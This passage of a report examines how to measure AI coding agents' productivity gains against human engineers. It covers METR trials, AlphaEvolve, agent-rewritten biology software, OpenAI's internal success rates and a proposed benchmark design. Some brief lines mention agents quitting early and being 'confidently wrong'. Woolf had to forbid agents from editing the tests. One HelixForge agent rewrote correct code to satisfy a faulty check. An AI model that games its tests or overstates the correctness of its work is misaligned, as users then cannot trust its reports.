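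Agents also made the recorded times less reliable. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their finished work, including how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, so the recorded times don't always compare work of equal quality.

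This is a serious problem for comparing models with unaided engineers. Engineers who still agree to work without AI may be those who never gained much from it, or those who need the money. An engineer who has relied on an agent for a year may also be slower without one than she used to be. In that case, a new human-only baseline would be lower than an old one, and models would appear to have improved even if they hadn't changed.

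### Estimating the missing baseline

If people won't do the work without AI, researchers can try to estimate how long it would have taken them. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes making these estimates for a fixed set of tasks and timing only people who use the latest AI. In its example, writing a basic JavaScript interpreter would have taken a programmer in 2022 about 80 hours. Timing fifty tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost around $10,000 for every new model, much less than paying people to do them without AI.

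Estimating human time instead of measuring it saves money, but the estimates can be far off. On the six NanoGPT records, the language model that METR used as a judge estimated 37% fewer hours than the contestants remembered. For one small patch, it estimated about 7 hours, while the contestant reported 40, most of them spent on reading and experiments that left no trace in the code. The contestants' figures may also be wrong, since they come from memory.

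Asking the model under test to estimate human working time is no better. In a preliminary experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Fable 5 predicted a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted about three times as long. Nobody timed professionals on those tasks, so these ratios are untested predictions. In the main experiment, most of the models' forecasts of their own working time were too high.

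People's estimates of how much AI helps them are easy to collect but hard to check. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, respondents typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gave reasons to doubt the size of the effect. More valuable work also doesn't necessarily mean faster work. An engineer who now builds dashboards she would never have attempted before may rightly report that her work is worth more, even if she finishes her old tasks no sooner.

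METR's *Notes* describe how Amy Deng instead analyzed existing records of 5,305 sessions between METR staff and the agent Claude Code to look for an upper limit on the productivity gain. Such records show what people asked for and what the agent did, but not how long the same people would have taken without it, or whether they would have done the work at all.

### One task and two assistants

After its second developer trial, METR considered redesigns that included a return to fixed tasks, which participants cannot choose or withhold. It has since piloted one in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further on new data. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 as an assistant and gave everyone eight hours of active working time.

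Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 had after eight hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is a real ratio of working speeds because it compares the times needed to reach the same level of quality. The ratio might be different at another level.

The design also avoids the refusals that damaged the earlier trial, since nobody has to work without AI. But the ratio compares two assistants, not a person with a model, so it is 1.8 however long an unaided engineer would have needed to reach the same performance. If she would have needed 40 hours, Opus 4.6 made people 5 times as fast and Fable 5 about 9 times as fast. If she would have needed 9 hours, Opus 4.6 saved one hour and Fable 5 saved about half the time. If she would have needed 6 hours, Opus 4.6 slowed people down, as AI tools did in the 2025 trial.

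The ratio also doesn't show what the people contributed. Fable 5 might have reached the same performance alone overnight, or it might have stalled after an hour until somebody pointed it to the right part of the script. An employer would staff the work very differently in the two cases. The limit also applies only to *active* time, so an assistant that runs well unattended can reduce the hours a person spends on the task without delivering the faster script any sooner.

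## Optimization work in companies and research groups

Since 2025, companies and laboratories have described a number of programs that a language model improved and people then used. Many of these programs are part of large systems, and users will complain if the programs break. But a company can use a faster program without knowing how long an engineer would have needed to write it, and nobody ran these projects as tests. Most accounts therefore lack the comparison with human engineers that a contest or timed experiment provides.

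### AlphaEvolve and Google's own code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) was among the first language-model systems to change software that a large company runs every day. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies a function that automatically scores any version.

AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores, known as a population. In each round, the harness picks one program from the population, adds a few others as sources of ideas, and sends them to a Gemini model. The model writes changes to the marked parts. The harness applies the changes, runs the scoring function and stores the new program with its score. This is a genetic algorithm in which the language model writes the mutations, as in the more sensible genetic algorithms that GPT-4 proposed in STOP.

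The population also includes weaker programs that differ from the best ones, because some changes, like the postponed library loading in the quantum-circuit program, are useless until combined with another change. To save computing time, the harness can run quick tests first and drop any program that fails them.

Novikov and colleagues report four results from Google's own systems.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | What it started from | Result | How Google checked it |
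|---|---|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines | The rule already in use | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | Simulation, then measurements in its data centers |
| The rule that splits up matrix multiplications in Gemini's training | A rule designed by experts | 23% faster on average, and 1% less training time | Input sizes that AlphaEvolve had not seen |
| An attention routine, part of how a model processes text | Code that a compiler had already optimized | 32% faster in one configuration | Random inputs, then review by experts |
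| An arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | The designers' optimized circuit | Unneeded bits removed | Review by the chip's designers |

The matrix rule is the clearest improvement on specialists' work, because experts had designed the old rule for the same purpose. Total training time fell by only 1%. If 23% faster means a speedup of 1.23x, the routine's runtime fell by about 19%, so the routine had taken only about 5% of total training time.

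Scheduling jobs is a packing problem. If the jobs on a machine use up its memory, its remaining processor cores sit idle because no other job fits. AlphaEvolve found a simple formula that leaves less capacity idle. In a fleet of a million machines, recovering 0.7% of capacity would be equivalent to adding 7,000 machines. The chip result is less impressive, since Google's ordinary design software later found the same improvement independently.

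Google did all of these checks. Its data center measurements are good evidence because they cover real work, but outsiders can't repeat them because the code and workloads are private. Anyone can check one of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results by multiplying out the published formulas. It is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Unlike most of the models' successes described so far, this method is a new algorithm rather than a known one applied in a new place.

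Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize such routines from months of engineering to days of automated experiments. No engineer worked on the same routine in parallel, so the months refer to how long such work had usually taken. The days also leave out the time someone spent writing the scoring function beforehand.

The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves its models to users, which cut serving costs by 20%. "Helped" could mean that the model found the main improvement or that it only implemented an engineer's idea.

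### Research software that nobody had optimized

Scientific software is in a very different state from Google's most expensive routines. Small academic teams often write it to go with a paper, and their careers depend more on new results than on maintaining old code. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues), a field report that OpenAI and academic partners published in July 2026, describes eight projects in which researchers used agents to repair, speed up or rewrite such software, mostly in biology.

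The largest speedup came from RustQC, which checks the quality of RNA sequencing data. It replaces 15 tools with one program that goes through the data once. On a dataset of 186 million reads (short pieces of sequence), the runtime fell from 15 hours 34 minutes to 14 minutes 54 seconds, a speedup of about 63x, and the numerical results were equivalent. Disk traffic fell from 2.5 to 0.1 terabytes.

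The old figure is the sum of the 15 separate tools' runtimes. A laboratory that ran them all at once on enough machines would have waited only for the slowest, so its waiting time would fall by much less than a factor of 63.

Merging the tools can't explain the whole gain either. The merged program must still do at least the work of the slowest tool, and running all 15 takes at most 15 times as long as running that one, so merging alone gives at most a 15x speedup. The remaining factor of four or more must come from faster code or using more processor cores.

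HelixForge inserts known mutations into real sequencing data so researchers can test whether other software finds them. An older tool, BamSurgeon, launched several outside programs for each mutation and then matched every edited read to the genome again. HelixForge edits the reads on a GPU and skips the second matching. On ten million base pairs from one donor, HelixForge was 59.6 times as fast as BamSurgeon, and the average error in how often each mutation appeared fell from 0.076 to 0.034. But the two programs ran on different hardware, so some of the speedup comes from the GPU.

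FastQC, another quality-control tool, gives the best evidence of how much faster old code could run. The researchers first had agents rewrite it in Rust, a language known for fast programs, and the new version ran three times as fast. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that FastQC's author declined to replace the original. The team then added the improvements to the old Java version, which also became three times as fast. The gain had not depended on Rust, and anyone who had looked for the same improvements in the Java code could have made them years earlier.

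| Program | State of the old version | Extent of the change | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| RustQC | 15 tools, each processing the same large files | Complete redesign | 63x |
| HelixForge | Several outside programs started for each mutation | Complete redesign for a GPU | 59.6x |
| FastQC | One mature Java program | Rewrite, then improvements to the original | 3x |
| HI.SIM, which simulates sequencing data | Repeated calculations, needless copying, many small file writes | A few local edits | 1.45x |
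| hifiasm, which assembles genomes | A C program with costly inner loops | Edits to the slowest parts | 1.17x on real data |

The speedups are largest where the old design was most wasteful. The improvement to hifiasm is even smaller than the 1.23x Google got on its matrix routine. This suggests that most of a 60x gain comes from waste accumulated in the old software, and that agents achieve gains of perhaps 20% where less waste remains. But the extent of the changes also differs, since the researcher who worked on hifiasm asked for targeted improvements to an existing program and nobody tried to redesign it.

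The compression library svb, which James Ferguson built with agents, is an exception to this pattern. Ferguson writes that most programs of this kind already run as fast as experts think possible, and that the agents treated that speed as unbeatable. Yet svb runs 1.7 to 2.9 times as fast as the most widely used Rust alternative. The project also produced a new way to decode several streams together without waiting for each number before decoding the next. Ferguson doesn't say how much of this idea was his. The accepted limit would have been a reason for the agents to stop, so it probably mattered that a person kept going.

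A skilled engineer could presumably have merged 15 tools that read the same file, but nobody had done it. Li and colleagues estimate that using RustQC for all the RNA datasets submitted to a major European archive in a year would save 1.2 to 3.7 million processor-hours. At an assumed five cents per hour, that is $60,000 to $185,000, spread over thousands of laboratories. No single laboratory would hire an engineer for its share of the savings. An agent makes the work cheap enough for a few enthusiasts to do, which is an advantage even if the engineer would have written an equally fast program.

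### Checking the science

Li and colleagues found that agents wrote code quickly but could not reliably tell whether the result was scientifically correct. The Decoder quotes Philip Ewels, who led RustQC, as calling agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss." He never let agents judge the accuracy of their own work and built an independent set of tests.

The errors were often hard to see. In bayesm, a package of statistical methods, agents rewrote existing methods in Rust and made them between two and twenty times as fast. They then added more advanced methods. These produced believable results, but in one of them the agent had inverted a control parameter, using 1/x instead of x. The researchers found another mistake in the same method only when they ran it on thousands of artificial datasets with known answers.

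A high rate of agreement can also leave many differences. An agent-written replacement for STAR, which matches RNA reads to a genome, gave the same result as the original for 99.815% of single reads in a test on 10,000 yeast reads. On a dataset as large as the one used for RustQC, the same rate would leave about 344,000 reads with different results. Most of the careful work went into raising agreement from 90% to this level, because the developers had to follow individual reads through both programs to see where they diverged.

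Tests can be wrong. In HelixForge, a faulty check reported a nonexistent problem, and the agent changed correct GPU code to fix it.

In seven of the eight projects, people therefore spent most of their time on tests, standards and unexplained differences. The exception was HI.SIM, where the new program's output had to match the old one's byte for byte. The agent built its own tests and needed essentially no help after the first instruction. An agent can thus do more alone when a computer can easily check the answer. Optimization is often easy to check because the new program's output can be compared with the old one's, but checking is much harder for a rewritten statistical method whose output is random by design.

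In the other seven projects, people designed the tests and investigated the failures, so the results measure a person and an agent working together. One project does include an indirect comparison with people working alone. MHCflurry, which predicts which parts of a cell's contents the immune system can detect, depended on an outdated machine-learning library. Earlier attempts by people to replace that library had failed because of small numerical differences. In early 2025 a developer tried again with the models then available and gave up after a week, having moved one component. In 2026 two newer agents, taking turns as writer and reviewer, finished the replacement between late January and mid-March under close human supervision. The comparison isn't an equal one, since the people who failed earlier may not have had seven weeks to spend on it.

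### A practitioner's test against established libraries

The biology projects mostly started from neglected code. Max Woolf, a data scientist, set a harder test in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026). He had agents write machine-learning algorithms from scratch in Rust and compared them with libraries that developers had improved for a decade or more, some of them already in C. He published his prompts and benchmark results, so other people can repeat the work.

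His first target was UMAP, an algorithm that turns data with hundreds of measurements per item into a simple map. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write the program and a set of timing tests whose inputs included 100,000 items with 768 numbers each. Testing different input sizes matters because an optimization that helps on one size can hurt on another, as with the tiny arrays in the Java study.

The wording of the request made a large difference. When Woolf told the agent to continue until the program was as fast as possible, it adjusted a few settings, gained little and stopped. He then asked for every test to run at least 1.2 times as fast as a recorded baseline, and banned changes to the tests and the use of "unsafe" code, which turns off some of Rust's protections against memory errors. With this target, the agent reached 1.2x and continued past it.

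This supports what Chen, Sun and colleagues suspected about repository benchmarks, where agents that couldn't see the expert's speed often stopped just short of it. A modest target that a test can confirm seems better at keeping an agent working than an instruction to do its best.

Woolf puts the total speedup after several generations of models at 2x to 20x, depending on the type of program. Small gains can compound to such figures, since four successive gains of 1.2x make a program about twice as fast, and sixteen make it about 18 times as fast. These speedups are measured against the program's own earlier version. The more relevant comparison is with the library, because an agent can make its own slow first draft 20 times faster and the result can still be slower than the library.

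Woolf's experiments are good evidence that an agent used by someone who isn't a Rust specialist can beat a respected library. They are weaker evidence about how an agent compares with a specialist. As in AlgoTune, the new program can specialize in ways that a public library can't. UMAP also has no single correct output, so a program can save time by producing a slightly worse map, which a timing test won't detect. Finally, nobody gave the library's developers the same target and number of days.

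### What agents finish inside OpenAI

The accounts so far describe projects that worked. OpenAI has published figures that also count failures, because they cover the tasks its researchers give to agents during ordinary work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

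Success rates differ greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving software, which runs finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

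Serving software is the most relevant category here because its speed largely determines what each answer costs. The 25% covers all kinds of changes to that software, including new features and repairs, so it isn't a success rate for optimization. It is still far lower than one might expect of OpenAI's models from the contest results.

A low success rate is compatible with the 20% cut in serving costs. Suppose serving costs $10 million a month, and an engineer has agents try 20 changes. Fifteen fail, and the other five each save 1%. Together they save almost $500,000 a month, while the failures take up only some agent time and the hours the engineer spends rejecting them. This works as long as she can recognize failures with little effort. If one of the fifteen looks correct but corrupts users' answers, it could cost more than the five successes save.

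The figures depend on several estimates. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report in the same series, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The task length of "two to four hours" is also an estimate, because nobody timed people on the tasks. In the six months before that report, more than half of the *successful* four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

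Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if they gave agents harder work as the models improved, and overstates it if they learned which tasks agents handle well and stopped assigning the rest.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. The contrast is large. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, which puts their 50% horizon at about that length. On METR's prepared tasks, GPT-5 had already reached more than two hours in 2025. The tasks and the ways of estimating human time differ too much for an exact comparison, but Naam is probably right about the direction, because benchmark tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which researchers' requests often lack.

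OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at list prices. In a survey, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power. These trades were hypothetical, so the percentages are better evidence of the researchers' enthusiasm than of the agents' value.

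The company's researchers said that people still came up with most of the central ideas behind its recent models, although some who work on the first stage of training credited agents with a share. One researcher doubted that people would remain better than agents at choosing ideas for long.

### From faster engineers to faster companies

If agents save engineers time, their companies should produce more. METR tested this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. In its 5 November report, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

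METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration in progress. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. For example, if progress went from 10 points a year to 20, AI would account for 8 of the extra 10 points. Staff mostly used the models as assistants, and models working entirely on their own contributed little.

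The same staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company's use of a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

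The two figures could both be right, though. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of their work and doesn't affect the other half, the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the old time, which is a speedup of only 1.85x.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies accelerate too. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public also can't check METR's tentative view that none will soon slow progress.

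Even with the full evidence, we could infer little about optimization from the result. A model can score higher because of better data, a new training method or faster code, and the index that METR used doesn't separate these causes. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, and METR warns that it may overstate the real improvement.

Anthropic is a single, unusual company, but *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records of code changes, assigned tasks and meetings. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the study compares changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet done so. This method assumes that both groups would have developed in similar ways without the tools.

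After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more sets of changes for review. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also found no sign that the tasks had become larger, which would have hidden a real gain.

Much of the extra code was delayed in review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers can check at most 20. With agents, the team writes 25, but each takes 15% longer to check. The reviewers can then check only about 17 a week, so the team finishes fewer changes than before.

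A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, summarized in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, similarly found that gains in coding activity shrank before release. Developers who used AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. The number of apps grew without a matching rise in downloads.

Optimization may suffer less from this bottleneck than other programming, because a reviewer can run the old and new versions and compare their outputs and running times. The reviewer still has to decide whether the team can maintain the agent's code. Neither study can show the net effect on optimization, because a finished task counts once whether it made a program 5% faster or 60 times as fast. The firms' records also end in March 2026, before the newest models appeared.

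### Chosen tasks and missing failures

Suppose 200 laboratories ask an agent to speed up their slowest program. The agent achieves nothing useful for 150 of them, makes modest improvements for 42, and makes the program more than ten times as fast for eight. If only those eight write about it, readers see eight successes and can't tell that another 192 laboratories tried. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are a selection that contributors submitted after finishing the work, and that they did not independently reproduce every result.

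The tasks people choose affect the comparison as much as the results they report. Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve where they could write an automatic scoring function, and Woolf picked algorithms with convenient timing tests. These were sensible choices, but they leave out cases like a slow web service with a dozen databases, where an engineer might contribute by finding out what is slow. OpenAI's figures and the 718-firm study avoid the problem of missing failures, but people still decided which tasks to give the agents.

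Selection can also hide successes. A company that finds a way to halve its computing costs may prefer not to tell its competitors, and Anthropic's redactions show that this concern affects what gets published. Because the public record can leave out successes as well as failures, it is a poor basis for estimating any success rate.

None of this matters much to a laboratory considering RustQC. It can run the old tools and the new program on its own data, compare the results and see how much time it saves. Whether an engineer could have written a faster program matters only if the laboratory has an engineer available to do it. A manager choosing between hiring that engineer and paying for agents does need to know which would produce the faster program, but no one gave an engineer the same 15 tools and the same number of weeks to find out.

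## What a benchmark that settled the question would need

Researchers could give engineers and agents the same slow programs, the same amount of time and the same hidden tests, and collect enough results to rule out luck. Nobody has yet done all of this in one study. Settling the question would take both a breadth test and an improvement test that measures solution speed.

Much of the advice on using people in such tests comes from other fields. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) presents 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. The guidelines are for trials that compare people working with AI to people working without it, but most of the advice also applies when people compete against an AI. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet checked whether studies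 that follow the guidelines are better.

### The breadth test

The organizers would start with a published catalog of algorithms, such as the index of a large reference work, and draw techniques from it at random within each field. If they chose freely, they would tend to pick famous techniques, which also appear most often in models' training data. Random sampling also lets the score estimate how much of the whole catalog someone can handle. If the catalog lists 600 techniques and an engineer can handle 70 of 100 drawn at random, she can probably handle about 420 of the 600, give or take 50.

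Specialists would then write a new problem for each technique without mentioning its name or its usual field. For example, a program must find the fewest panels needed to repair 10,000 damaged floor tiles, where each panel covers either one tile or two that share a side. Placing two-tile panels wherever they fit can use more panels than necessary. In a row of four damaged tiles, a panel over the middle two leaves a single tile at each end, so the repair takes three panels instead of two.

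Coloring the floor like a chessboard makes every two-tile panel join a black tile to a white one. The problem is then the same as pairing as many workers as possible with jobs they can do. This is bipartite matching, which has fast textbook algorithms.

Before writing any code, participants would have half an hour to describe a technique and explain why it fits. They could give only one, because a model that listed twenty might be right by chance. Everyone would then learn the intended technique and have two hours to implement it. Hidden tests would use inputs so large that a program with a much slower algorithm couldn't finish.

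Separate scores for recognizing and implementing techniques would reveal different weaknesses. An engineer who recognizes 45 of 100 techniques and can implement 90 mainly needs help seeing what kind of problem she has, while a model that recognizes 80 and implements 50 needs help with the code. The breadth score is the number of problems on which a participant both recognizes the technique and implements it.

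Some problems should be decoys. For example, if each panel had to cover three tiles, the chessboard trick would no longer work, and a participant who still answered "bipartite matching" would have reacted to the story about the floor instead of analyzing the problem. The organizers should also give some participants a plain version that asks directly for a matching. The drop in performance from the plain version to the disguised one would show how much of the difficulty, for both people and models, comes from recognizing the problem as a matching.

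One group of engineers would have no reference works. Another would have textbooks, documentation and saved web pages instead of an ordinary search engine, since those now return answers written by AI. If the reference works raised the implementation score much more than the recognition score, that would support the view that engineers can look up an algorithm only after they know what to look for. Models should take the test both with and without the same reference works.

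Participants also need comparable tools. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a distinction between performance, what someone achieves on a test, and competence, the underlying ability. A model that can't run code may fail the floor problem because it has no way to find a small mistake, and an engineer may fail because she has never used the test's editor. Neither failure shows that the participant didn't know about matching.

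### Programs for the improvement test

The test should use programs that nobody has optimized yet. The organizers could find them through complaints about slow software, rather than through successful commits as GSO does. Forty companies and research groups could each supply every such complaint from one three-month period, including those that never led to a speedup. The organizers would draw complaints at random and freeze each program as it was when the complaint arrived. Some programs will have no worthwhile speedup, as in real work, and the test should record how long engineers and agents spend on them before giving up.

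Each task needs a program that still builds, a realistic workload and a way to check the output. METR lists similar conditions for its cost comparisons and warns that each one narrows the range of work and could make agents look more useful than they are. The organizers should publish how many complaints they had to drop. If they drop 300 of 500, the results describe only the 40% they could turn into tests.

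Participants need feedback, but they shouldn't see the data that decide their score. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 722 computing routines, generates practice inputs from one secret number and the final inputs from another. It recommends unlimited practice scores and a single final submission. The improvement test could use the same arrangement for engineers.

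The organizers should also time the unmodified programs as if they were submissions. When Liu and colleagues did this for the 32 programs in Accelerate Bench, the measured speedups ranged from 0.923x to 1.017x, although the code hadn't changed. With errors of that size, you can't tell a 5% improvement from noise using a single timing.

### Who takes part

Claims about human performance have sometimes rested on very few people. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) describe a claim that a classifier had outperformed humans at labeling images, based on a study with only one human annotator. They recommend testing the tasks on a small group first, reporting how much participants differ from one another, and recruiting people from outside the research team.

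Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to define participants by their expertise and their familiarity with AI. For the improvement test, researchers could recruit one group with at least five years of professional programming experience and another that has spent at least two years mainly on performance work. An agent might beat most of the general group but lose to most of the specialists, and averaging the two groups would hide that difference.

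Pay affects who takes part and how hard they try. METR considered higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments after many developers in its second trial refused to work without AI. This test should pay at least $150 an hour, the rate in METR's first trial, with a bonus for speedups on the hidden workload. Participants shouldn't be able to choose their tasks or withhold any.

Each task would have three arms, or conditions:

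- an engineer with compilers, profilers and documentation, but no AI
- an agent working without human help
- an engineer who can use the same agent

The organizers would randomly decide which tasks each engineer does and whether she does each one alone or with the agent. Every engineer would work under both conditions but never do the same task twice, because she would remember her first solution. METR also considered keeping each developer in one condition for the whole experiment, but expected this to worsen the problem of refusals and make differences harder to detect.

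Some engineers in the human-only arm may use AI anyway. Kelly and colleagues recommend recording which tools people use, but keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis. If the organizers removed an engineer who asked a model for help with a very difficult program, they would also remove one of the hardest cases from the human-only results.

The benchmark also needs to define the agent precisely, because the same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. In tests by Cui and Ma, Claude Opus 4.7 made a text-processing program 23.5 times as fast with the OpenCode harness, but only 1.04 times as fast with Claude Code. On an image-processing program, it did more than twice as well with Claude Code as with OpenCode. The organizers should choose the model version, harness and settings before they draw the tasks.

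The third arm shows whether the engineer still contributes anything. Suppose that after eight hours engineers typically reach 2x, agents 3x, and engineers with agents 3.1x. An employer would then have little reason to assign an engineer to such a task. If engineers with agents reached 6x instead, the engineer would be well worth her pay, even though agents alone did better than engineers alone.

### Equal time and equal cost

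The organizers would save each participant's best program after 1, 4, 8 and 40 hours of active work, and later run the saved versions on the hidden workload. The results at these four points would show roughly when the lead changes, if it does. Participants would have to choose their best program using only the practice scores, because a choice based on the hidden results would benefit from luck.

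A snapshot one hour into a 40-hour attempt is not a fair measure of what an engineer can do in one hour, because an engineer with a week may spend the first morning reading the code, but with only an hour she would try the quickest fixes. Separate groups should therefore work on some of the tasks under the shorter time limits, and know about those limits from the start.

The benchmark would need separate tables for results at equal time and at equal cost, because an engineer could beat an agent given the same time but lose to one given the same budget. At $150 an hour, eight hours of an engineer's work cost $1,200, which would pay for 40 eight-hour agent runs if each cost $30. The equal-time table would compare the engineer with one run, and the equal-cost table would compare her with the best of 40, chosen by practice score.

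The two kinds of limit can also differ greatly between models. Budanaz and colleagues gave three models the same limit on tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and one needed up to 32 hours to use its allowance. In FrontierCS 2, Mang and colleagues calculated how each agent would do under different cost limits. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest budgets and Claude Opus 5.5 at the largest, but the DeepSeek costs are minimum estimates.

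Cost should include the computers used for experiments, which made up most of the agents' spending in METR's speedrun study. It should also include the time a person spends checking the agent's patch. Two hours of review at $150 an hour would raise the cost of the $30 run to $330, so the engineer's $1,200 would pay for three reviewed attempts instead of 40.

### Review by maintainers

A project's maintainers might never accept the fastest patch, so they should review the final patches from all three arms and say which they would merge and how many hours of repair each would need.

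The maintainers who grade the patches shouldn't know who wrote each one. Kelly and colleagues recommend removing identifying data, showing the work in random order and using graders who have no other role in the study. They also suggest checking how well the graders agree, because a score has little value if it depends mostly on which maintainer read the patch.

Removing names may not hide where a patch came from, since agents often write comments in a recognizable style. The organizers could strip the comments from one copy of each patch and ask the maintainers to guess which arm it came from. With equal numbers of patches from the three arms, random guesses would be right a third of the time. If the maintainers are right 80% of the time, their opinions about AI may have influenced their judgments. Removing comments makes a patch harder to maintain, so some maintainers should judge the original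 version.

The organizers would need to define the main result before the test begins. It could be the share of tasks on which the agent's program is faster than the engineer's after eight hours, with any incorrect or unmergeable patch counted as no improvement. Without a definition set in advance, the organizers could calculate a dozen measures at four time limits and report the one that favors the side they expected to win. Kelly and colleagues ask for a single main outcome for this reason. They also ask for a clear statement of any support from the company whose AI is being tested.

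### How many tasks

Suppose each task gives one independent comparison between an agent and an engineer, with no ties. If the two are equally good, the agent should win about half. Let p be the agent's true win rate, the share it would win over an unlimited number of similar tasks. The approximate number of tasks needed to distinguish p from 50% is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(p × (1 - p))) / (p - 0.5)]²

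The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which would find a difference in 5% of studies where none exists. The value 0.842 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the true win rate is p.

For a true win rate of 60%, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing this by 0.1 and squaring the result gives about 194 tasks. Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, which replaces 1.96 with 2.807.

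| True win rate of the agent | Tasks needed, 5% threshold | Tasks needed, 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,329 |
| 60% | 194 | 330 |
| 65% | 85 | 145 |
| 75% | 29 | 51 |

A small study can detect only a large difference between the agent and human engineers. With 32 tasks, as in Accelerate Bench, the agent would need a true win rate of about 74% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50%.

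A real study would need more tasks than the table lists. Some comparisons will end in a tie, especially on programs that nobody can improve. If 30% are ties, getting 194 decisive comparisons requires about 277 tasks. The comparisons also aren't fully independent if each engineer works on several tasks, because an exceptional engineer affects the results of all her tasks. The usual correction multiplies the number of tasks by 1 + (m - 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per engineer and ρ is the correlation between results from the same engineer. With ten tasks per engineer and a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises from 194 to 369.

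### Why more runs don't replace more tasks

Repeated attempts can't make up for a small set of tasks, even though agents are easy to rerun. Suppose an agent beats the engineer's program on 30 of 50 tasks, and ten repetitions give the same winners every time. The agent has then won 300 of 500 comparisons, which would almost never happen between equally good competitors if the comparisons were independent. But repetitions of the same task aren't independent, so the study still contains only 50 tasks, and two equally good competitors would often split 50 tasks at least as unevenly as 30 to 20.

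*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Running the model more times gives a more precise estimate of its accuracy on the chosen questions, but doesn't show how it would have scored if the organizers had drawn different ones.

How much repeated runs help depends on where the variation comes from. NIST describes two sets of questions, one about simple tables of data and one about whether logical arguments were valid, on which the models averaged about 83%. Compared with the argument questions, the models answered the same table question more consistently from run to run, but their accuracy varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore help more with the tables, and repeated runs would help more with the arguments.

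Optimization tasks still need repeated runs because results can vary widely between attempts. Budanaz and colleagues ran the same agent 20 times on each of four routines. On one routine, the results ranged from about half to 100 times the original speed. They calculate that comparing two agents with one run on each of 40 routines can detect only speed differences of at least roughly 1.3x to 2x.

A reasonable plan would use several engineers and several agent runs per task, but count each task once. Three engineers and five runs give 15 pairs to compare. If the agent is faster in nine of them, it scores 0.6 for that task.

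### Parity needs a margin

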